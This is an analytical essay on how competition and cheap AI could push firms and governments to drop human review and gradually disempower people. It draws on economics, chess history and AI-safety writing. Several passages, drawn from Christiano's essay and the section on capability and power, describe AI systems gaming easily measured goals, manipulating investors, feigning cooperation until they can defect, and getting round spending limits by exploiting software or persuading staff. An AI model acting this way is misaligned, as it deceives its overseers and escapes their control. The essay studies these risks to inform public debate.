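When the AI is in charge, the employee's effort matters only if the AI finds nothing. She therefore works less than if she were in charge, and even less as the AI improves. Athey and colleagues compare this to falling asleep at the wheel.

Suppose α is 0.9, β is 0.5, the employee's favourite project is worth 1 to her, and effort e reduces her payoff by e²/2. She then chooses e = 1 − 0.5E if she is in charge and e = 1 − E if the AI is.

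| AI's success rate (E) | Employee's e when in charge | Firm's payoff | Employee's e when the AI is in charge | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.00 | 0.90 | – | – |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

If the AI succeeds 60% of the time, the firm should leave the employee in charge, and it would do even better without AI. The example is tilted in the employee's favour, because in it she always finds her project without AI. But it shows how a useful tool can lower total performance by making people careless.

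A firm may even prefer a less reliable AI, or one whose suggestions its staff dislike. In a hiring example from Miller (2020), managers who favour applicants like themselves might relax if an AI shares their bias. If an unbiased AI recommends other people, the managers have a reason to read every application to argue for their own choice.

However, this reason for keeping people in charge is temporary. Once E reaches α, which happens at 90% in the example, the firm always does best to give the AI authority, no matter how hard the employee would otherwise work.

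Handing decisions to AI can also become more efficient as their number grows. Gans (2017), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, considers what happens if human judgement gets worse as one person monitors more kinds of situation. Beyond some point, it is then better to give the machine authority. A firm that uses cheap AI to make many more decisions with the same number of supervisors will reach that point sooner.

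### What happened to human–computer chess teams

Chess has one of the longest records of people working with machines that were overtaking them. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue computer, the world champion Garry Kasparov played the first match of "advanced chess", in which both players consulted a computer.

"Freestyle" tournaments later allowed any combination of people and computers. Two amateurs, rated 1685 and 1398, won the 2005 event with the help of three computers, beating teams of strong grandmasters, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Grandmasters are usually rated above 2500, but skill with the computers had mattered more than skill at chess.

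Teams of humans and machines never had an overwhelming advantage over machines alone, though people still cite that result as evidence that the teams are better. A team running Hydra, a powerful chess computer, won the next event, as ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* reports. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a stronger program from 2013 to judge 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 and about as many by computers playing alone. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose the stronger program's preferred move, but their errors were slightly larger on average than the computers' errors.

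Gwern writes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that from around 2007, human–computer chess teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong move. In a 2017 freestyle chess tournament, a computer playing alone finished first and the best human–computer team finished third.

People have kept a role longer in correspondence chess, where players have days to think and can use computers. *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (Edwards, 2023) explains what a human world champion still contributes. With White, he picks openings that lead to fixed pawn structures and long manoeuvring, even if the computer rates the position exactly equal. With Black, he avoids his favourite defence, because playing it out of personal preference risks losing. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* describes the game as an early warning for other disciplines.

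The chess record fits the meta-analysis, since people improved the machine's results while they had knowledge it lacked, and later made them worse. But chess has fixed rules, and both sides see the whole board. A nurse may know that a patient is hiding something, and a loan officer may know that the local factory is about to close. People in such jobs should stay useful for longer than they did in chess, at least until the software gets the same information.

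### Speed, and systems that act on their own

Human review that improves decisions may still take too long. Suppose an AI needs an hour to analyse a case and a person needs an hour to approve the result. Removing the person makes the process twice as fast. If a better AI does the analysis in six minutes, removing the person makes it eleven times as fast. The reviewer works at the same speed as before but now takes up 91% of the total time.

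Gwern argues that AI systems that only advise will lose to systems that act. He draws on Amdahl's law, the principle in computing that the steps left slow limit how much a whole process can speed up. His clearest case is high-frequency trading, where a firm that waited for human approval would miss nearly every trade. The same speed makes mistakes expensive. In 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour, before its staff could stop it.

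Gwern wrote the essay in 2016, in reply to Holden Karnofsky's proposal that advanced AI should work like Google Maps. Karnofsky called such a system a tool. It calculates the best route and shows it to a person, who decides whether to take it. An agent does the same calculation and then acts on the result. Since only the last step differs, a company that has built a good tool can often turn it into an agent cheaply.

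Gwern thinks most users will prefer an agent to a tool that only gives advice. Someone who asks for directions wants to reach a place and would rather not drive. He also expects agents to be more intelligent, because a system learns and reasons better if it can choose which data to study, how long to think and when to look something up. An agent can always limit itself to giving advice, so in principle it can match any tool.

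The argument about intelligence doesn't show that agents need authority over anything outside the computer. A company can let a system choose its own training examples without letting it spend money. The argument from speed is stronger, but it applies mainly to decisions where minutes matter. Saving an hour of review makes little difference when a planning office takes six months to approve a building.

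Gwern also points out that human error causes most airline accidents, and doubts that pilots make flying safer overall. But accident statistics leave out the crashes that pilots prevent. Gwern accepts that unusual situations, regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents. He adds that one fault could affect many systems at once, as when someone hacks a whole fleet of drones.

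### What falling prices change

AI can get cheaper even after it stops improving. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, about 725 times less.

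The price of matching a given score falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it, by 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to about 5-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the overall fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. New abilities can be expensive at first because harder tasks often take more steps, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* explains. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that AI companies are selling at a loss, so subsidies may explain part of the fall in prices.

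Another reader distinguished the price of an AI's answer from the price of being able to trust it, which includes retries, checks and the person who signs off. This matters for delegation because cheaper AI doesn't reduce the cost of human review. If an AI's answer costs 30 cents and the review costs $8, the 725-fold fall cuts the total from $8.30 to just over $8. The firm saves less than 4% unless it also drops the review, in which case it pays almost nothing.

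This hardly changes whether review is worth its cost for a decision the firm already makes, since dropping the review saves $8 either way. It matters more for decisions that were previously too expensive to make. A shop might use AI to set a separate price for every item each hour, or a bank might use it to reassess every customer each night. Each of these decisions may be worth only a few cents, too little to justify an $8 review, so the firm never involves a person.

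Cheap AI can also displace human reviewers who catch more errors than it does. If errors cost $1,000 each and occur in 2% of decisions, a person who catches half of them saves an average of $10 per decision, enough to justify an $8 review. If an AI check that costs one cent catches 30% of the errors first, the error rate falls to 1.4%. The person's review then saves only $7, so the firm drops it. With only the AI check, 1.4% of decisions still contain errors, compared with 1% with only the person and 0.7% with both.

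### How competition turns a saving into pressure

An insurer without rivals could continue human review out of habit or principle. In the original example, a reviewed claim costs $13.30: 30 cents for the software, $8 for the review and $5 for the errors the reviewer misses. An unreviewed claim costs $10.30, including $10 for errors. Dropping the review saves only $3 per claim, but that is 23% of the cost of settling it. If settling claims is the firm's whole business and its profit margin is 5%, it can't match the prices of a rival that passes this saving on to customers.

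Competition also magnifies the problem of losses the firm doesn't bear. If each error costs customers another $9,500, the full cost of a claim is about $108 with review and $200 without. Customers who can't see this difference when they buy a policy will choose the cheaper insurer, so the firm that skips review grows.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, describes this as a kind of evolution. Developers produce many versions of their systems, build new ones from old ones, and copy those that sell. If firms and armies get better results from systems that need less supervision, those systems spread, even if nobody wants less supervision in general. Hendrycks also expects selection to favour selfish and deceptive AI, but that doesn't follow from the cost of review alone. For thousands of years people have bred dogs to be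 obedient, and buyers may also prefer AI systems that do what they are told.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, focuses more on how automated firms interact. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), he imagines companies automating their management one after another and trading mostly with each other, because automated partners respond faster. If one company refuses to automate, others take its place, so persuading any single company to hold back changes little.

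The advantage of automating can grow as others automate. Suppose two companies must each approve a deal, and approval takes a person one day and software one minute. The time for a deal falls from two days to about one when the first company automates, and then to two minutes when the second does. The last firms to keep human approval therefore face much more pressure to automate than the first firms to automate did.

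### When a firm can afford to refuse

Some organisations can keep human decision-makers even when AI is cheaper. An $8 review makes up 60% of the insurer's cost per claim, but it would add only 0.04% to the price of a $20,000 operation, too little to drive patients away. Some customers also prefer a human decision and will pay for it. A private school whose teachers mark every essay may attract more parents than a cheaper one that uses software.

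Many offices have no direct rivals. A tax authority, for example, doesn't lose taxpayers to a faster one. Budget cuts may still push it to hand decisions to AI, but a legislature can decide that human review is worth paying for. Armies are closer to firms in a competitive market, since a slow decision can lose a battle. Even among competing firms, a rule that requires all of them to have people review claims removes the disadvantage of doing so, as long as the rule also binds foreign competitors.

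Competition can also eliminate firms that delegate recklessly, but this may take a long time. Suppose firms that drop human review save money every year but each have a 2% yearly chance of a ruinous mistake. About half of them will still be in business after 34 years, by which time they may have driven out the careful firms. Managers learn sooner when errors are frequent and the losses follow quickly.

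The case for delegation is therefore strongest for frequent, low-stakes decisions in competitive markets, especially where speed matters or other people bear the losses. It is weakest for rare decisions where the decision-maker would bear large losses, provided people can still improve on the AI's decisions.

Firms can also limit what they delegate. Trading programs make decisions without human approval, but their owners usually restrict what the programs may trade and how much they may lose. These limits add little delay because a person sets them in advance and software enforces them. Competition can force a trading firm to stop approving each trade without forcing it to drop the limits, although a rival with looser limits may earn more until something goes wrong.

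## How many small delegations could add up to a loss of control

An insurer that stops reviewing small claims can start again next year, so its decision alone is not a loss of control. The worry is that most firms, government offices and media companies will make the same kind of decision, until few need people to do their work. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state in this way, through small improvements in AI, without any AI system seizing power.

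### Why institutions serve people

People can direct institutions by voting or by choosing what to buy, which Kulveit and colleagues call explicit control. But institutions also serve people without anyone having to campaign for it, because they can't run without people. A company that needs engineers has to pay them well, and a government that relies on income tax gains from having healthy, educated taxpayers.

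When AI does the same work for less money, employers no longer need people to do it, and people's explicit control then weakens too. Someone without a wage has little to spend, and a strike does not stop the work if software can replace the strikers.

Soldiers can check their commanders' power by refusing orders. In August 1991, members of a Soviet special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Automated weapons that obey whoever commands them would remove this check, even if the constitution stayed the same.

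Human staff also limit the harm institutions do. A casino profits from addicts, but a dealer may send home a man who is gambling away his rent. Software that maximises the casino's takings would keep him at the table unless someone had designed it not to. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to pursue an institution's incentives more aggressively than people do, including incentives that already work against the public.

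Today people can often use one institution to correct another. Voters can make a government regulate a harmful industry, and journalists can expose a government that fails to. This stops working if people lose influence over all these institutions at once. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying and media. AI-generated media can change what voters ask for, and governments that depend on AI companies may write rules that speed up automation.

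Small delegations could add up to a loss of control without any AI system disobeying anyone. *Gradual disempowerment*, published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also argues that people could lose power even if developers prevent AI systems from scheming or seeking power.

### From taxing wages to taxing AI firms

Imagine a country where workers earn $500 billion a year and companies make $200 billion in profit. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%. Then AI takes over most paid work. Wages fall to $100 billion, and profits rise to $900 billion, mostly at AI firms.

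| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from wages | $150 billion | $30 billion |
| Tax from profits | $40 billion | $180 billion |
| Share of this revenue that comes from wages | 79% | 14% |
| Time for a $10 billion school programme to pay for itself, if it raises wages by 5% | 16 months | 6.7 years |
| Time for a $10 billion data-centre subsidy to pay for itself, if it raises profits by 5% | 5 years | 13 months |

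The government collects more money than before, so its budget shows no sign of trouble. But a minister who cares only about revenue now has a reason to move money from schools to data centres.

Suppose ten AI firms pay nearly all the tax on profits, about $18 billion each. A firm could then bargain over regulation by threatening to move abroad, while a teachers' strike would put almost no revenue at risk. The firms might ask for permission to automate hospitals and courts, which would reduce wages further. Voters could still elect a party that refused, but it would have to explain how to replace the lost taxes.

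The chain could break at several points. The government could tax profits more heavily, and voters might insist on good schools whether or not they bring in revenue. Governments already pay for many things that earn them nothing, such as hospices. The example shows only how governments' financial incentives would change. The best evidence on how closely governments follow such incentives comes from countries that rely on oil revenue.

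### The comparison with oil states

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made this comparison in 2025 and called the danger the "intelligence curse". The name comes from the resource curse, the theory that countries rich in oil or minerals often grow more slowly and have worse governments because their rulers can get money without a productive population. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their income from AI to lose their reason to invest in people. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

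Some oil states have treated their people much better than others. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both had long-ruling autocrats and similar resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog find that autocrats spend more on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

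Democracies have done better. Norway had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

Scholars also disagree about whether the resource curse exists. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, describe a large body of work linking oil to autocracy, weak bureaucracies and civil conflict. They argue that events particular to the Middle East and North Africa explain much of what looked like a worldwide pattern.

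An oil field keeps its value for decades with little new invention, while an AI company has to keep improving its models or lose customers to a rival. Competition could pass much of the gain to buyers through lower prices and leave AI firms with modest profits. But people without wages would still have little to spend, and the profits might go to the owners of scarce land, chips and electricity instead. Oil states also still need people to run their armies and ministries. If AI could do that work too, rulers would depend on their people even less than oil-rich autocrats do now.

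### Losing control through goals that are easy to measure

An earlier account of gradual loss of control begins with a flaw in the AI systems themselves. In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) argues that trial and error works well for goals that are quick to measure and badly for the things people actually care about. For example, a campaign can test which messages win votes, but it can't test in the same way whether a candidate would help create the society a voter wants.

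Reported crime is another of his examples. Suppose it costs the police $5,000 to prevent a burglary but only $50 to discourage a victim from reporting one, by making the report form longer. An AI system that tries thousands of methods and keeps whatever lowers the figure will end up lengthening the form. Donald Hobson, who uses this example in a comment on the essay, expects people to notice quickly and fix the system. He thinks the system would go through many such fixes before it found a trick that nobody noticed.

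Christiano agrees that fixes will work for a while. But as the systems get more complex, people will need AI to find and correct the faults, and that AI will have easily measured goals of its own. Investors would still own profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world, but they would lose effective control because their advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded.

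Christiano's account depends on a failure of what he calls intent alignment, which means building AI that tries to do what its operators want. Kulveit's argument applies even when AI does what they want. The insurer's software settles claims as its manager wishes, and the government's software correctly predicts that data centres will bring in more tax than schools. Better alignment would therefore remove much of Christiano's problem but leave the incentives in the tax example unchanged. Christiano thought the most likely outcome was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

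The second half of his essay describes something closer to a takeover. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence and behave well only until they can safely stop cooperating. In one of his endings, military leaders give an order and nothing happens, which could result from the scenario in either half of the essay.

### Whether people can keep power without being needed

Institutions can keep looking after people, and people can keep their rights, after they stop being economically useful. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments pay them pensions and politicians compete for their votes.

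But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and human staff run the pension offices, courts and police. No country has tested what happens to people's rights when hardly anyone works. Owning shares has a similar weakness. A pension fund may vote at every shareholder meeting of a company run by AI, but its vote has little effect if everything the fund knows about the company comes from the company's own systems. Legal rights protect people best when those people can find out what is happening and get someone to enforce the law.

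An AI adviser loyal to its user could help with both. In a comment on Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman expects people who have fairly well-aligned AI to use it immediately to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as manipulation by click-maximising websites. He thinks partial loss of control is unstable, so people will either recover or lose nearly everything.

Shulman's objection works better against Christiano than against Kulveit, because honest advice alone can't solve a competition problem. The insurer's adviser would truthfully report that dropping human review saves money, and each customer's adviser would truthfully recommend the cheaper policy. Human review would disappear even though everyone had received good advice. People would have to act together to prevent this. AI could help them by drafting agreements and checking who keeps to them, but large companies could afford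 far more of it than ordinary citizens could.

People might also keep an income without a job. If a public fund held $300,000 in shares for every citizen and paid out 3% a year, each would receive $9,000. Shares in AI firms could make such a fund much larger. The payments would protect people from poverty, but they wouldn't guarantee them a say in government. Living standards in Oman rose quickly under a ruler nobody elected. People who rely on payments the government can cut are in a weaker position than workers employers need. Shares in each citizen's own name would be harder to take away.

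The remaining hope is that people will see the process coming and agree to stop it. In 1987, countries agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and they largely succeeded. They have had much less success with climate change, although scientists have warned about it for just as long. Manufacturers could replace the chemicals fairly cheaply, whereas fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy. AI that did most paid work would be more like fossil fuels, because giving it up would make almost everything more expensive.

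People may also disagree about whether anything is wrong. Christiano points out that people really would be getting richer for a while, and that a country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. People have the most bargaining power while institutions still need them, but that is also when there is the least evidence of harm.

### What the fall in workers' share of income can show

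If AI were already making workers less necessary, their share of national income should fall, and in the United States it has. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income (the total income from producing goods and services) in the third quarter of 2026. This year is on course to be the first since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half.

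The other half includes profit, rent, interest, the earnings of self-employed people, taxes on production, and an allowance for the wear of buildings and machines. Employees' combined pay can rise even when their share falls. If total income grows by 10% while their share drops from 51% to 49.6%, their combined pay rises by 7%. The economy grew quickly that quarter, at an annual rate of 4.3% after inflation, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

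A separate official series from the Bureau of Labor Statistics covers businesses outside farming and counts part of the earnings of the self-employed as pay for work. Its figures are higher, and they show when the fall happened:

| Period | Workers' share of nonfarm business income |
|---|---|
| Late 1960 | 66.2% |
| Early 2000 | 63.9% |
| Since 2010 | mostly 54 to 57% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
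| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |

*U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) provides the long-run data, and Popular Information's *a new low for american workers* provides the figures for 2000 and the second quarter of 2026. More than half of the drop in workers' share of national income since 2000 had happened by about 2010, over a decade before ChatGPT. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001. AI systems that could replace office workers did not exist then. GDN Online, a news site, attributes the long decline to factors such as weaker unions and globalisation.

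AI might still explain the recent part of the fall in workers' share of income. GDN Online links the drop in the second quarter of 2026 to productivity growing faster than wages. But Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the productivity gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*).

Inflation is another candidate. In the second quarter, the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.2% after inflation, while consumer prices rose at about 5%, so most of the growth in current dollars came from higher prices. Wages often adjust more slowly than prices, which lets profits rise first. The Bureau of Economic Analysis reports that profits increased by $400.9 billion that quarter, compared with $74.4 billion the quarter before. The larger increase equals about 1.3% of gross domestic income.

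The AI boom can also raise profits without replacing anyone. When technology companies buy chips for new data centres, the chip maker's profits rise immediately, whether or not the data centres ever do an employee's job. This lowers workers' share of income, so a fall in that share is weak evidence that employers need fewer people.

Quarterly figures also fluctuate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Sector* (2026), which covers a slightly broader series, shows the workers' share falling at an annual rate of 4.9% in the second quarter and 2.9% in the third, but rising at 1.8% at the end of 2025. The Bureau of Economic Analysis also revises its numbers, so the 51.0% that Daily Tidings' *Oregon Paychecks Fall Behind* gives for employees' share in the first quarter may not be exactly comparable with the later 49.6%.

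If the nonfarm labor share kept falling at its average pace since 2000, about 0.4 percentage points a year, it would stay above 40% until the mid-2050s, and businesses would still depend heavily on human work. Kulveit's argument therefore requires a much faster fall. One year of quick decline is weak evidence that such a fall has begun, because the decline has several other possible causes. A large drop in total pay, or in the share of government revenue that comes from wages, would be stronger evidence.

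### What the speed of progress changes

Suppose AI takes over 80% of paid work over five years. Most democracies would hold only one or two national elections in that time, and governments would have to redesign taxes and welfare while people were already losing their jobs. But the change would be obvious, and most of the people who used to do the work would still know how to do it.

If the handover takes 50 years, there is time for a dozen elections, but it may never be the main issue in any of them because AI takes over only 1.6% of work in an average year. Meanwhile, if an office stops training people to do the work and careers last 40 years, half of those who could do it will have retired after 20 years. The office still has the right to take decisions back from the software, but fewer and fewer of its staff could make them.

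Christiano thinks both of his scenarios are worse if progress is relatively fast. In his replies to comments, he says the slow decline he describes might last only a few years before AI transforms everything. If progress were even faster, the danger would arise inside an AI company before most institutions had handed much control to AI. Gradual disempowerment is therefore more of a concern if progress is moderate or slow than if it is as fast as the most aggressive forecasts.

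The handover could also continue after AI stopped improving. Once AI could do most jobs, falling prices and competition would give firms reason to keep replacing people for years. A slowdown in AI progress would prevent this only if it came while institutions still depended on people.

A small group of workers can have great bargaining power if nobody can replace them. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports on the US East and Gulf coasts for three days and won a pay rise of about 62% over six years. That did little for workers elsewhere. If AI replaced people in nine jobs out of ten, the remaining workers might have more bargaining power than ever, while most of the population had almost none.

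## The case that people will keep control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect people to remain necessary because someone has to tell AI systems what to do and check what they have done. The argument for gradual disempowerment assumes instead that firms and governments will one day need hardly anyone. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes AI as a tool that people can stay in control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. "Normal" does not mean minor here, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They present this view of AI as the median outcome and put no probabilities on it.

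### Invention, products and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages that move at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product, and after that people still have to change how they work. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives an example of each stage: a language model, a code editor built on it, people using the editor to make simple apps, and software that adapts to each user.

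The last stage can take decades. American factory owners began buying electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but many replaced the steam engine with one large motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The big gains came in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged their factories.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) concludes that the speed of capability gains matters less than most people think. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, so managers, regulators and customers have many chances to shape the result.

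Critics dispute both the timing and its implications. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, compares AI to search engines and smartphones, which spread within years. It also argues that even a slow transformation can be fundamentally different from earlier ones. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, broadly sympathises with the sceptics but thinks their best arguments concern only speed and scale. Slower change could therefore delay a loss of control without preventing it.

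The stages also take almost no time inside an AI company. Its researchers can use a new model as soon as they have trained it, without having to design a product or persuade customers.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. An AI system gets most of its power from what people connect it to, such as bank accounts, machines and other software. Many limits on that power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

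Suppose a firm lets an AI agent buy supplies, and its bank blocks any spending above $500 a day. A much more capable agent will choose better supplies but still can't spend $501. It could get around the limit only by finding a flaw in the bank's software or by persuading an employee to raise it. Capability helps with both, so the distinction between capability and power becomes less reliable as AI improves. Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends partly on their prediction that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

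"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. It compares this to the Industrial Revolution, when weavers began supervising machines and stepped in when one got stuck. Control here includes audits, automatic shut-offs and giving a system only the permissions it needs, as well as approving individual decisions. Early evidence from software work is consistent with this prediction. In a 2025 Anthropic survey, staff reported using the company's AI model Claude in 60% of their work, but most said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of it. They supervised and checked the rest.

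### From delegating a task to an intelligence explosion

In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart showing how far it had automated its own research. Narayanan responded that readers were treating six different things as one. The table gives examples of how each could happen at an AI company without the next one happening.

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Task delegation | A researcher asks an AI to write the code for an experiment, then checks it |
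| Task automation | The AI writes and tests the code without help |
| Process automation | AI systems choose, run and interpret a whole series of experiments |
| Faster progress | The company's models improve more quickly than before |
| Recursive self-improvement | The improved models speed up work on their successors |
| Intelligence explosion | Each round speeds up the next by enough to keep the pace rising |

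Narayanan's main evidence comes from programming. AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies. These companies still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, although a year earlier many people had expected them to produce vastly more and need no engineers. Narayanan finds it unclear whether users are better off.

Research also faces what has been called the production-progress paradox. Individual scientists have become more productive, but science as a whole has slowed down by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

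Narayanan therefore expects no sudden change even if AI can do every task that people know how to specify. People would do the essential but hard-to-define work between those tasks, and they would limit the overall pace. He calls this human bottleneck "a good thing". He argues that people don't have to approve every step, as long as they can intervene at enough points and companies invest in helping them understand what the AI is doing.

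METR's guess that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent speed-up weakens part of this argument. People still ran the research, so progress can speed up a great deal before anyone automates the whole process. Narayanan could reply that a benchmark index may exaggerate real progress, as counting lines of code does. Even if the speed-up is real, it doesn't show that Anthropic's staff have lost control of the research.

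Narayanan makes one large exception for "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would build their successors in a closed loop. He accepts that the balance between people and AI could then break. In 2025 he and Kapoor had written that their framework would hold even if AI systems improved themselves. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He still doubted that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

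Narayanan and the AI Futures Project disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Both regard a closed research loop as dangerous. The project's forecasters think companies will probably close the loop soon unless someone stops them, while Narayanan thinks it would be better to regulate the loop than the amount of computing power a company uses.

### Why the weakest step gains value

Economists have a reason to expect people to stay important after AI takes over most tasks. Many tasks are complements, so doing more of one is of little use without more of the others. A builder who can draw plans a hundred times faster doesn't finish a hundred times as many houses, because construction still takes as long as before.

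In *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a model of this kind to study automation since the mid-twentieth century and simulate what AI might do next. The key parameter is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can make up for another. They set it below 1, so the scarcest tasks, or weak links, hold back the whole economy.

Here is a simple version with an elasticity of one half. AI does tasks that start with 90% of the weight in production, and people do the remaining 10%. If a is the amount of AI work and h the amount of human work,

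output = 1 / (0.9/a + 0.1/h)

The human share of income in the table assumes that workers receive what their work adds to output, and that h stays at 1.

| Amount of AI work (a) | Output | Human share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 53% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 92% |
| Unlimited | 10.0 | 100% |

Even unlimited AI work raises output only tenfold, and nearly all the income goes to the people who do the remaining tasks. But if AI work can easily replace human work, output has no such limit and the human share of income falls. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, a hundredfold increase in AI work would cut that share from 10% to about 1%.

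In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb model production as a set of steps whose qualities multiply, so one bad step spoils the product. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a process has ten steps and a person does the last one. If the other nine each have a quality of 0.9, raising the human step from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.019 to the quality of the result. If AI raises the other nine to 0.99, the same improvement adds 0.046, more than twice as much. With the other steps automated, the worker can also spend all her time on her own, which makes it harder for a machine to match her.

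But the multiplication also increases the damage from a poor human step. With nine steps at 0.99 and a person at 0.90, the quality of the result is 0.82. If an AI that also scores 0.99 replaces the person, it rises to 0.90. This fits what Vaccaro and colleagues found, which is that where the AI alone is better, a human reviewer lowers the quality of the result on average.

Firms have the most to gain from automating the steps where labour is expensive. Jones and Tonetti assume that, on average, the next tasks to be automated are those with the highest labour costs. So when a human step becomes more valuable, firms have more reason to automate it.

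A worker can be the bottleneck in a process without controlling it. Someone who carries boxes between two automated machines may limit the whole factory's output and earn a high wage, but he doesn't decide what it makes. Weak links will keep people in charge only if the remaining human steps include the important decisions.

AI research may have a weak link of this kind. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model so that AI improves only slowly at judging whether a good test result will be useful in the real world. TED-AI then arrives in February 2029, about 20 months later than in the version where that judgement improves as fast as other research skills (June 2027). The slow rate is an assumption, but the comparison shows how much one slowly improving skill could delay TED-AI.

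### Distrust of algorithms

People might also keep making decisions themselves because they don't trust machines. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do. The participants could stake their pay on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts chose it less often, even when they had seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made similar mistakes.

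Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants made estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then received advice. They moved their estimates further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. National security professionals relied on the algorithm less than other participants did, and were less accurate as a result.

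The two results are compatible, because Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes and Logg's had not. In a 2025 review of 163 studies, Xin Qin and colleagues offer another explanation, that people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and when the task doesn't seem to need personal treatment. If so, distrust will fade wherever AI visibly improves, and last longest in work such as psychotherapy.

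The preference for dealing with a person has already faded in some places where we might have expected it to last. In a field experiment with about 70,000 job applicants, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel let some applicants choose between a human interviewer and an AI voice agent, and 78% of those given the choice picked the AI. Human recruiters still made the hiring decisions.

Distrust is also easy to overcome. In 2018 Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and that the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. A company that wants its staff to accept automated decisions may only have to let them make minor changes.

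### Liability and the duty of human oversight

Law can slow delegation even where people trust the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after its website chatbot misinformed him about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected this. In the European Union, a new directive makes producers liable for defective software, including AI, without requiring victims to prove negligence. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

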